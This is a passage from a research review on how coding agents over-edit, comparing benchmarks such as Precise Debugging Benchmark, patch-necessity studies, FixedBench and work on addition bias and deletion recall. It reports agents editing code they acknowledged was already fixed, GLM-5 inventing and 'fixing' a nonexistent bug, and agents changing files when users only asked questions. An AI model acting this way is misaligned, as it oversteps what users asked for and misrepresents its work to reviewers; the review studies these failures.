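| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor measurements as one JSON list instead of one record per line. |
| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a number and an index. It also gave the plot scatter points, mean lines, a legend and a grid. |
| Fallback data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added its own list of common words to ignore. |

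These percentages come from the heaviest rewrites, so they are weak evidence about ordinary repairs. They also depend on which models wrote the repairs. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530, and excluding those lowers the share with defensive checks to 53.0% and raises the share with data-flow rewrites to 69.7%. Five models independently labelled a sample and agreed well on most categories, but only moderately on changed outputs, which are probably the most harmful category. For example, GPT-5.5's repair would break a program that reads the processor measurements line by line, and the function's tests would not catch it.

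### Planted bugs and an instruction to edit little

The ambiguous prompt in these experiments may have caused some of these additions. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) told every model to make minimal edits. They used language models to plant one-line bugs, up to four per program, in solutions from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

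They score a repair by its precision and its recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{edited lines needed for the bugs it fixed}}{\text{all lines edited}}, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{bugs fixed}}{\text{bugs planted}}$$

To decide whether a model has fixed a particular bug, the evaluation applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, adds only the model's edits closest to that bug, and runs the tests. Suppose a program has two bugs, and a model fixes both but edits eight lines. If one line is enough for each bug, the precision is 2/8, or 25%, and the recall is 100%. To allow for other solutions, the scoring accepts fixes up to two lines longer than the known one, provided the tests fail without the extra lines. If the model's two fixes each needed three lines, the precision would therefore be 6/8, or 75%.

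GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed on 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%. More than half of the lines these two models edited did not need editing, even though the prompt asked for minimal changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar pass rates (75.7% and 78.1%) but much higher precision (about 72% and 71%), a difference that a benchmark reporting only pass rates would not show.

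The two imprecise models had a recall of about 71%, lower than their pass rate. Chai and colleagues take this as a sign of rewriting. A rewritten program can pass as a whole even if the part near any one bug fails when the researchers transplant it into the original code.

The percentages depend on which bugs are in the benchmark. Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 examples that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. With those examples included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision rises to 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 78.1%. In an early pilot with mechanical bugs such as a swapped operator, leading models reached at least 90% on both pass rate and precision. Zhu and colleagues planted similar bugs, so the instruction to edit minimally and the two-line allowance probably explain some of the difference between the two studies.

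Newer models did better, but their precision still trailed their pass rates. On a second set, with bugs spanning several lines and some in files from real projects, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and a precision of 77.8%. Chai and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a sample of the one-line bugs. It could run the tests, but its precision was only about 50%.

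Defensive checks were much rarer here. Among repairs that fixed every bug but edited too much, 66.8% of the edits changed code that was already correct, and only 9.8% added redundant checks. The 9.8% is not directly comparable with the 64.2% above, because Zhu and colleagues looked only at the most heavily rewritten functions and counted a repair if it contained any such check, whereas Chai and colleagues put each edit in one category. The instruction to edit minimally may also discourage additions more than rewording.

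### Patch size in real repositories

Bugs in real projects aren't planted, so researchers usually use the developers' patch as the reference. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, collected the patches of 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025. For each task a system resolved, they divided the number of lines the system changed by the number the developers changed, then averaged the ratios for each system.

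All 28 systems wrote larger patches than the developers. The median system changed 121.78% more lines and edited 13% more files, and its patches had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Agentless, which takes a model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose its own, had the smallest excess, at 17.62%.

At the other extreme, a submission from the Chinese company Z.ai changed 15,143% more lines than the developers did. Of its 341 patches, 320 contained tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fix, so this comparison counts an agent's tests but not the developers'. The four systems with the largest excess also had the highest shares of patches containing tests or reproduction scripts.

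Tests don't explain the whole difference. Luo and colleagues found no test files in the 376 resolved patches from Trae, an agent that combines several models, but its patches were still about twice as large as the developers'.

Some of the remaining difference may come from averaging ratios, which gives great weight to tasks where the developers changed very little. Suppose the developers fixed one bug by changing 1 line and another by changing 50, while an agent changed 5 and 46. Both changed 51 lines in total, but the ratios are 5 and 0.92, which average 2.96, so the agent's patches appear to be 196% larger. Both measures are valid, but only the average reflects how much the agent overdid the one-line fix.

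Patch size also varies with the harness. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 82% more lines than the developers did when it ran in a system called Lingxi, and 691% more when it ran in SWE-agent. Part of that gap comes from files for testing and reproducing bugs, which appear in 43 of SWE-agent's 333 resolved patches and in none of Lingxi's.

### Undoing each piece and rerunning the tests

A line count cannot reveal whether the project needs the extra lines. Goel and colleagues tested this by removing them. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written in GitHub's Copilot CLI, of which 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified. They undid the pieces of each patch one at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. Necessity precision, the share of pieces that the tests require, can be written as

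$$n(u)=1-O(S\ominus u), \qquad NP=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} n(u)$$

Here $S$ is the patched program, $U$ is the set of pieces, and $S \ominus u$ is the program with piece $u$ undone. $O$ is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. $NP$ is 1/4 for the four-piece patch to the date-reading function described earlier. The main results use only the pieces that are code, because the tests an agent writes cannot affect its SWE-bench score.

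On SWE-bench Verified, the agents scored 0.887 on average and the developers scored 0.864. Of the 18 models, 11 left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and the three Gemini Flash models left more.

The average scores, 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers, make patches with several code pieces look tidier than they are. Each patch counts equally in the average, and half of the developers' patches contain a single code piece. Undoing the only piece brings the bug back, so such a patch automatically scores 1. This is why developers average 0.864 even though an estimated 33% of their code pieces are unneeded. For agents, the share of unneeded pieces is about 26%. Among patches with at least two pieces, the scores are about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. Agents do slightly better in all three comparisons.

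The agents' patches were still large. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to Luo and colleagues' figure. The ratio was 1.09 without test files, and 0.86 when documentation and comments were also excluded. The extra pieces, meaning all test edits plus anything else the tests did not require, were 61% tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting.

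Many maintainers would want at least some of those tests, so treating every added test as over-editing would count useful code as unneeded. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code and measured how many the tests detected. The agents' tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

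### What the unneeded code changes

Code that the tests do not require can still affect users. Goel and colleagues had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol write short programs that call the changed code and print the results. They ran these programs with and without each of 3,559 unneeded pieces of code, and again on the developers' version. The output changed for 89% of the pieces, for example because a nearby input started or stopped raising an error.

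| Effect of the unneeded piece | Share |
|---|---|
| Makes the program behave like the developers' version | 35.5% |
| Changes behaviour that the developers left alone | 44.6% |
| Gives mixed results, or matches the developers' version neither with nor without the piece | 8.4% |
| Has no detectable effect | 11.5% |

The 89% covers two different cases. Over a third of the pieces do something that the developers' patch also does but the tests don't check, so removing them would make the patch worse. Nearly half change behaviour that the developers did not change, which is much closer to what people mean by expanding the scope. Few of the pieces are inert, so a reviewer cannot safely skip them.

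### A different oracle reverses the comparison

Goel and colleagues used these results to build a stronger oracle. It treats a piece of code as needed if the tests require it, or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. The agents' average rises from 0.887 to 0.925, but the developers' rises from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents' lead of 2.3 percentage points becomes a deficit of 4.5 points. Twelve of the 18 models now score below the developers, and none scores above them. On patches with at least two code pieces, the deficit is 11 points.

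The new oracle corrects a weakness in the tests, but it favours the developers because it uses their patch as the standard. Any piece of that patch with a detectable effect automatically counts as needed. Of the 432 unneeded developer pieces that the researchers checked, 363 had such an effect, and the oracle reclassified all 363 as needed. An agent's piece counts as needed only if it matches what the developers happened to do. A piece that handles an extra case still counts as unneeded, even if the maintainers would have welcomed it.

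A third rule treats the two sides alike by accepting any piece that changes behaviour at all. The agents again score higher, 0.978 to 0.970. This rule is too generous because it also accepts the unrequested changes that a cautious maintainer would object to.

| What makes a code piece needed | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
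| The tests fail without it, or it matches the developers' behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

Choosing between these rules would require people who know the projects to judge which pieces they would keep. Goel and colleagues prepared such a study, with 80 pieces to label, but have not carried it out. They offer an indirect check instead. Of the pieces that the tests mark as unneeded, 43% lie outside every function the developers edited, and the test results identify pieces outside those functions much better than size does. The other 57% lie in functions the developers also edited, where it is harder to tell excess code from a different style of fix.

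### Differences between models and longer tasks

The 932 patches not for SWE-bench Verified came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. Most of these tasks ask for a new feature. The table compares several models on both benchmarks, using the tests alone as the oracle.

| Author of the patch | SWE-bench Verified: resolved | SWE-bench Verified: necessity | DeepSWE: resolved | DeepSWE: necessity |
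|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Developers | – | 0.864 | – | 0.785 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |

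On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate barely predicts how much unneeded code it writes. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolve nearly the same share of tasks, but Sonnet leaves 0.34 unneeded pieces of code per task and Gemini leaves 1.23. The harness makes little difference. Three models averaged 0.926 unneeded pieces per task in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI on the same tasks, although patch size differs greatly between harnesses.

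The agents' small advantage is no longer clear on DeepSWE. They average 0.797 and the developers 0.785, but no individual model is clearly better than the developers and two are clearly worse. The patches contain about six times as many pieces, and 58% of the excess pieces are code, up from 21% for bug fixes. So the finding that most of the excess is tests and documentation holds for bug fixes but not for larger features.

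Models that solve more DeepSWE tasks also tend to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between success rate and necessity precision is −0.59, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. It is still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved. Stronger models may build more than the request calls for, or they may implement requested parts of a feature that the tests don't cover. Goel and colleagues did not run their behavioural checks on DeepSWE, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

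The score depends heavily on the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, developers' patches score only about 0.5, and the two models that Goel and colleagues tried score about 0.6. Professional developers are unlikely to waste half of their code, so the tests probably cover only part of what the patches are for.

### Why the studies disagree

Applying all the measures to one patch removes much of the disagreement. Suppose a project's developers fix a bug by adding two lines to a function, and an agent adds the same two lines, a six-line input check that no test requires, and a 16-line test in another file.

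| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines changed, including the agent's test | 12 times the developers' |
| Lines changed, without the test | 4 times the developers' |
| Edit precision: needed lines out of the eight lines of code | 25% |
| Necessity precision, if the check is well away from the fix | 50% |
| Necessity precision, if the check is directly above the fix | 100% |

The last two rows differ because neighbouring lines count as one piece. Goel and colleagues' method can therefore miss excess code right next to a correction, where defensive checks often go. This limitation probably does not explain the agents' good scores by itself. If the needed pieces contained large rewrites, the agents would change more lines of code than the developers, but the median model changes fewer.

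The tasks differ as well. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model is given a function without its tests or the code that calls it, so it has to guess what inputs the function will receive. It must also return the whole function, so a rewrite takes no extra step. An agent working in a repository can check how the rest of the program uses the function and replace a single line. That may well encourage smaller edits, but Claude Code's precision of about 50% on planted bugs suggests that tools and test feedback are not enough to produce them.

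The studies of planted bugs also lack a human comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared models' fixes with the smallest known repair but did not ask programmers to fix the same 400 functions. Developers' patches in real projects contain plenty of code that the tests do not require, so people might also score above zero on excess edit distance.

The two studies' rankings of the models agree only in part. Claude models do well and Gemini Flash models do poorly both on isolated functions and in repositories. Results for OpenAI's models are less consistent. GPT-5.5 is among the heavier over-editors on planted bugs, while in repositories three GPT-5.6 models have some of the highest necessity scores and change roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer lines of code than the developers. The newer models may over-edit less, or working in a repository may reduce over-editing. Zhu and colleagues tested none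 of the 18 models in Goel and colleagues' study, so the results cannot show which explanation is right, but running the same models on both kinds of task would.

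## Editing code that needs no change

Estimates of how much unneeded code agents write depend on the reference that researchers choose. When the code is already correct, researchers don't have to choose one, because the right patch is empty. Maintainers often face this situation when a user reports a bug that somebody has already fixed, or when a duplicate report stays open after the fix. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

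FixedBench, their benchmark of 200 stale reports, tests whether coding agents abstain, which means leaving the code unchanged because no change is needed.

### How FixedBench works

Gloaguen and colleagues drew the tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and added the developers' fix to each project. They then gave the agent the original issue as though it were still open.

In the best condition, the project's history is available, with the fix as its latest commit (a recorded change), and the tests are ready to run. In the worst condition, there is no history, and the agent must install the software the project depends on before it can run anything.

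Gloaguen and colleagues score a patch by discarding all changes to tests, documentation and comments. If any other change remains, they count the agent as having edited needlessly. This rule treats a pointless renaming and fixing a bug in the next function as equal failures. The researchers did not ask maintainers whether they would have wanted any of the edits.

The five main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Even in the best condition, they edited working code in 35% to 65% of tasks when the prompt contained only the issue. Adding a test to the project that an agent could run to see that the bug was already fixed helped only somewhat. The share of tasks in which the model left the code unchanged rose from 65.0% to 72.7% for Sonnet and from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

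### Four ways of giving the task

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts. "Issue" contains only the bug report, and "Edit" adds a request to edit the codebase. "Reproduce" tells the agent to reproduce the bug and then fix it. "Abstain or fix" also tells the agent to try to reproduce the bug first, but if the bug is absent, the agent should report that and change nothing. The table shows how often two of the models left the code alone, which was the right response in every task.

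| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, best condition | GPT-5.4 mini, best condition | Sonnet 4.6, worst condition | GPT-5.4 mini, worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

Asking for a reproduction made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse by 13 points. Adding the option to stop helped both models, even without the project's history. It did no measurable harm on the original SWE-bench tasks, where the bug was still present. Sonnet resolved 72.0% of them with the issue alone and 72.5% with "Abstain or fix".

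Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents hold back when the prompt presents inaction as a success, but the agents may simply be following a direct order. The "Reproduce" prompt continues "Then fix the issue", with no condition attached, so an agent that obeys it literally has to edit something. "Abstain or fix" specifies what to do in exactly the situation the benchmark creates. A prompt that called an empty patch acceptable, without specifying when to submit one, would help separate the two explanations.

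ETH SRI Lab, which created FixedBench, found the same pattern on a different set of tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer and less familiar projects. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 24% of these tasks when given only the issue, 30% when told to reproduce the bug first, and 77% when told it could abstain. When given only the issue, the Claude models and Z.ai's GLM-5 abstained in about half the tasks, and most other models in fewer than 30%. In the 135 newer tasks, the issue names the version of the code that had the bug, but most agents never compared that version with the current one.

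### Agents that noticed the fix and edited anyway

To find out what led to the edits, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the actions in Sonnet's runs. They checked 50 runs by hand and found that about four in five of the labels it assigned were right, and that it found three quarters of the labels a person would have assigned. The table covers the best condition with the issue alone.

| What Sonnet did | 130 runs that left the code alone | 70 runs that edited it |
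|---|---|---|
| Looked at the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 18 of the 70 runs with needless edits, Sonnet had acknowledged the fix and edited anyway. In the other 52, it apparently never found out about the fix, so ignorance explains more of the edits under this prompt.

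When the prompt asked for a reproduction, Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 28 of the 69 runs where it edited the code, it also acknowledged that the bug was gone. Under "Abstain or fix", the two figures were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 80.5%. Trying to reproduce the bug mostly helps an agent discover that there is nothing to fix, and whether it then edits the code depends on the rest of the instruction.

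The agents that edited usually found something else to repair. In 87.1% of Sonnet's 70 runs with needless edits, the agent fixed a problem similar to the reported one, and in 47.1% it made an edit that did not change the program's behavior. ETH SRI Lab describes a run in which GLM-5 discovered that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then invented a bug in unrelated code and "fixed" it without checking whether the edit changed anything.

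More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four reasoning effort settings to 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at the higher ones. That rise is smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points, and the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, gave 60.5%. Extra reasoning may help slightly, but changing the prompt had a much larger effect.

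### Leaving a bad fix in place

FixedBench also tests the opposite case, where the code does need an edit. Gloaguen and colleagues had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the tasks and kept 150 of its failed patches. They applied each patch to the project and then gave stronger agents the original issue. The agents usually made no edits.

| | Sonnet 4.6, Issue | Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, Issue | GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or fix |
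|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited correct code (ideally 0%) | 35.0% | 19.5% | 39.5% | 11.5% |
| Edited partly fixed code (ideally 100%) | 29.3% | 18.7% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| Resolved the issue in partly fixed code | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

An agent that could tell a good fix from a bad one would edit the partly fixed code far more often than the correct code. Neither model did so under either prompt. The small gaps between the first two rows mean little, because the two sets contain different tasks and the 150 that GPT-5 nano had failed are harder.

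The prompt that reduced needless edits also made the agents leave broken code unchanged more often. Sonnet's rate of wrongly doing nothing rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 77.3% to 93.6%.

Without GPT-5 nano's patches, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks. The bad patches thus cut their success by more than two thirds. With the issue alone, about 30% of Sonnet's runs that did edit the partly fixed code succeeded, as did about 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Those rates are close to the ones on the untouched code, so most of the loss seems to come from runs that attempted no repair. (The agents may have attempted only the easier cases, which would flatter these figures.)

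A bad patch can be hard to recognise because it may remove the reported symptom. In the earlier example, a shop's program crashes on the price "1,200". Suppose someone has patched it to delete only the first comma. An agent that tries "1,200" gets 1200 and may conclude that the bug is gone, though "1,200,000" still causes a crash. Reproducing the reported case helps with stale reports, but it would mislead the agent here.

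Agents have similar trouble seeing what is wrong with their own patches. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real changes that introduced a defect that developers repaired only later, and gave 11 models the original tasks. On average, the models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best result, from Claude Opus 5, was 24.5%. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to the models, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the models could usually write the repair once they knew it was needed.

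### Similar tests of newer models

In later experiments, newer models still edit code that needs no change. These experiments use different tasks and stricter or looser rules than FixedBench, so their results do not show whether FixedBench scores have improved.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the reported bug was already absent. Only 10.7% of runs ended with an empty patch and a statement that the bug was not there. The rate was 11.5% when the agent also had a tool for handing the task to a person, which counted as an acceptable ending. An empty patch without the statement counted as a failure, so the failure rate of nearly 90% does not measure how many runs edited the code. About a fifth of the runs without the tool did not finish, mostly because they used up their 80 steps.

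In 66% to 96% of the runs without the tool, depending on the model, the agent had successfully executed code related to the issue before making any edit, so a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle.

Some agents edit code when nobody has reported a fault. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue in the user's role. In one scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

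The count includes edits to comments and documents, which FixedBench would ignore. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automatic labels three times, each time over an edit of that kind. In a clearer case, DeepSeek was asked how feasible a change would be, and it made the change before reporting that it was feasible. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes how agents also keep editing clean code when a user repeats a request to refactor it.

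### Is it a bias towards action?

Gloaguen and colleagues call the needless edits an "action bias" and suspect that it comes from training on tasks that always need a patch. Two studies outside bug fixing also suggest that models are biased towards acting. One of them, *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that six models deciding whether to use a tool were much more accurate when a tool was needed than when none was. Shi and colleagues trace this to a constant offset inside the model, which favours using a tool even when the internal signals for and against are equally strong.

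*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in areas such as travel booking and file management. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single difference makes acting wrong in the other. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should hold back. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back, with 79.0% accuracy compared with 76.5% when it should act.

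Other evidence suggests that models edit working code because they have mistaken beliefs about it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to fix the most important bug in programming-contest solutions. The models had no tests or record of earlier rounds, and they could answer that there was no bug. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke the code in 29.3% of the rounds that started with working code, and repaired it in only 6.2% of the rounds that started with broken code.

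Wang-Lin and colleagues then compared the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programs it confidently judged to be buggy and programs it judged to be sound. They found a pattern associated with "this code has a bug". Suppressing this pattern stopped the model from editing sound code, which suggests that it makes those edits because it mistakes sound code for buggy code. But suppression also stopped useful repairs, and a small model working without tests may not behave like a large agent that can run them.

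The FixedBench results as a whole fit better with agents accepting whatever the situation suggests about the state of the work than with a simple "action bias". Action bias describes what agents do to correct code, but a pull towards editing would have helped on the partly fixed code, where both models mostly did nothing. A bug report implies that there is something to fix, and Gloaguen and colleagues liken the agents' behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe. An earlier patch for the same issue implies that the work is finished, which may be why agents left so many bad patches in place.

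In some runs, Sonnet acknowledged the fix and edited anyway because it misjudged what counts as success, which is a separate error. A clear instruction can correct that error, as "Abstain or fix" largely did. But the instruction does not help an agent tell a sound fix from a bad one, and it made both models edit less whether or not the code was right. Only better checking of the code could make them edit less when the code is right and more when it is wrong.

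## Adding code more often than removing it

Addition bias is the tendency to solve a problem by adding something when removing something would work as well or better. It could explain some oversized patches, because an agent might write a helper or a special case without considering deleting the line that causes the problem.

### Addition bias in people

Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz published the best-known experiments on whether people prefer adding to removing in *Nature* in 2021. They gave 1,585 people eight tasks that could be solved by adding or removing things, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. In one task, 94 people had to make a grid pattern symmetrical by filling or clearing squares. Of these, 73 added filled squares, 18 removed them and 3 kept the same number.

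A Lego experiment tested whether people reject removal or just don't think of it. A roof rested on a single small block at one corner of a wide pillar, above a toy figure. Participants earned a dollar for making the roof steady, minus 10 cents for each brick they added. They could earn the full dollar by removing the small block and laying the roof on the pillar, and 40 of 98 people did so. In another group, whose instructions also mentioned that removing bricks was free, 60 of 99 people found this solution. Adams explains in UVA Today's *New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More* that both groups knew the rule when the researchers quizzed them, so the reminder contained nothing new. Distracted people were more likely to add, and practice on similar puzzles made people remove more.

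The researchers conclude that people tend to think of additions first and often settle on one before they consider removing anything. People did remove things that were plainly out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich.

*More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021) objects that the materials favoured adding. The instructions always put "add" before "subtract", the basic Lego instructions mentioned only the price of adding, and the grids started with more empty squares than filled ones.

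Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* lists a 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues as successful, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found much less bias toward adding. Adults in their study showed no preference on neutral grids. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers counted solutions that mixed adding and removing as additive. Swedish adults were more likely than American adults to remove. The order of "add" and "take away" in the instructions made no difference, which weakens one of Fischer's objections, though only 55 adults did the task.

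### Language models on similar puzzles

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave puzzles of this kind to the language models of the time, repeating most prompts hundreds of times. The table gives shares of the valid answers.

| Task | Models that mostly added | Models that mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Make "abb" a palindrome by adding or removing one letter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (100%), GPT-3.5 Turbo (99.5%), Llama 3.1 405B (97.9%) | None |
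| Make towers of 5 and 4 Lego bricks equally tall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (100%), Mathstral (100%), GPT-3.5 Turbo (76.4%) | Llama 3.1 70B (98.1%) |
| Change a ham and cheese sandwich that contains banana | GPT-3.5 Turbo (63.3% took something out and also put something in) | Llama 3.1 70B (100%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (99.9%) |
| Improve a summary the model wrote itself | Mistral 7B (59.4% longer) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (98.4% shorter), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59.2% shorter) |

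Santagata and De Nobili report a preference for adding "across all tested models", but of the tasks in the table, only the palindromes fully support this. In a separate task, four models had to suggest an arithmetic operation for two numbers, and all four chose addition or multiplication more often than subtraction or division. The sandwich result resembles the human one, since most models removed the plainly wrong ingredient. The Lego prompt is ambiguous. The wording is "the fewest number of pieces", and removing a brick leaves eight in total while adding one leaves ten, so Llama may have read the request differently. A thousand answers to one prompt show how strongly a model prefers an answer to that prompt, but they are weak evidence about other problems.

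*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-4o on the grid puzzle and on editing a summary. In some versions, removing took fewer steps than adding. Overall, 54.2% of people's answers and 96.2% of GPT-4o's were additive.

| Task | People who added | GPT-4o answers that added |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, both ways equally efficient | 69.1% | 95.6% |
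| Grid, removing more efficient | 40.3% | 96.3% |
| Summary, both ways equally efficient | 62.5% | 98.9% |
| Summary, removing more efficient | 49.6% | 94.1% |

People switched to removing when it saved work, while GPT-4o's behavior hardly changed. In the summary task, asking for an "improved" summary instead of a "changed" one raised the share of longer summaries from 48.3% to 62.7% for people, and from 93.3% to 99.6% for GPT-4o.

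GPT-4o got many of the puzzles wrong, but even its correct grid solutions used addition 95.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for people. It is harder to explain why GPT-4o wrote long summaries when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote short ones. The set-up probably matters, because Uhler and colleagues required the new length to differ from the old by a minimum number of words. All these models are old, and none of the tasks involves code.

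### Code that developers removed and agents kept

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, looked for the same tendency in patches for SWE-bench Verified. They took five models that had all run in the OpenHands harness and measured deletion recall, the share of the developers' deletions that a model also made:

$$R=\frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|}$$

Recall here is the share of lines deleted by the developers' patch that the model's patch also deletes. On 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. So even successful patches missed about a third of the developers' deletions on average.

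The models had usually found the right place. They edited the correct file for over 92% of the deleted lines and the correct function or class for 68% to 74%, but removed the line itself in only 45% to 52% of cases. (That is lower than the average recall because tasks with many deletions weigh more when every line counts equally.)

Often, the models wrote a condition that bypasses the old code, a pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues call Guard-and-Go. In this invented example, a customer reports that prices in euros lose their cents. The developers fix it by deleting the line that rounds the price, and an agent instead adds two lines above it:

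```python
def total(price, quantity, currency):
    if currency == "EUR":          # added by the agent
        return price * quantity    # added by the agent
    price = round(price)           # the developers deleted this line
    return price * quantity
```

The reported case now works, but prices in dollars still lose their cents. A language model classified 29.0% of the passing patches in this category. In the most common form, as in the example, the old code still handles every input except the reported one. 61.1% of these patches were larger than the developers' patches.

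A patch with low recall can still be correct. A patch records a rewritten line as one deletion and one addition, so the developers' deletions include lines they rewrote. An agent may also have fixed the problem equally well elsewhere. A guard can even be the more cautious choice. If the dollar prices were supposed to be whole numbers, the agent's patch would be right and the developers' would introduce a new fault. Qlose, the repair tool that minimises changes in behaviour, might well select the guard for this reason.

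Ebrahimi and colleagues checked how often solutions pass the tests while keeping code that the developers removed. For 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' patch, they added a check that fails if a chosen piece of the deleted code is still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made 136 attempts. Of these, 86 passed the original tests, but 29 of those 86 still contained the old code.

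Goel and colleagues' necessity precision misses this problem because it measures only the changes a patch makes. The agent's guard in the example would count as fully necessary, since the euro test fails without it. An agent can therefore score well on necessity and still leave in code it should have removed.

### Tasks whose answer is deletion

In an ordinary repair, an agent may keep old code because the task also requires other work. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks from real commits that only delete code. The model receives the whole file. Claude Opus 4.8 got 79% of the tasks right, the best result among the 12 models, and the weakest got 18%. For ten of the models, most failures were incomplete deletions. The 200 tasks are the hardest of 79,074 candidates by size and number of separate deletions, so these rates probably understate how well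 models handle everyday deletions.

The researchers then gave the models more help. Telling them to delete code and pointing them to the right region did not help consistently. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the exact lines to remove, it almost stopped leaving them behind, but its success rate rose only to 80.5% because it now deleted neighbouring code or added something. Failing to think of deletion cannot explain those errors. A small model improved after its developers added deletion examples to its training, which suggests that models struggle partly because they lack practice.

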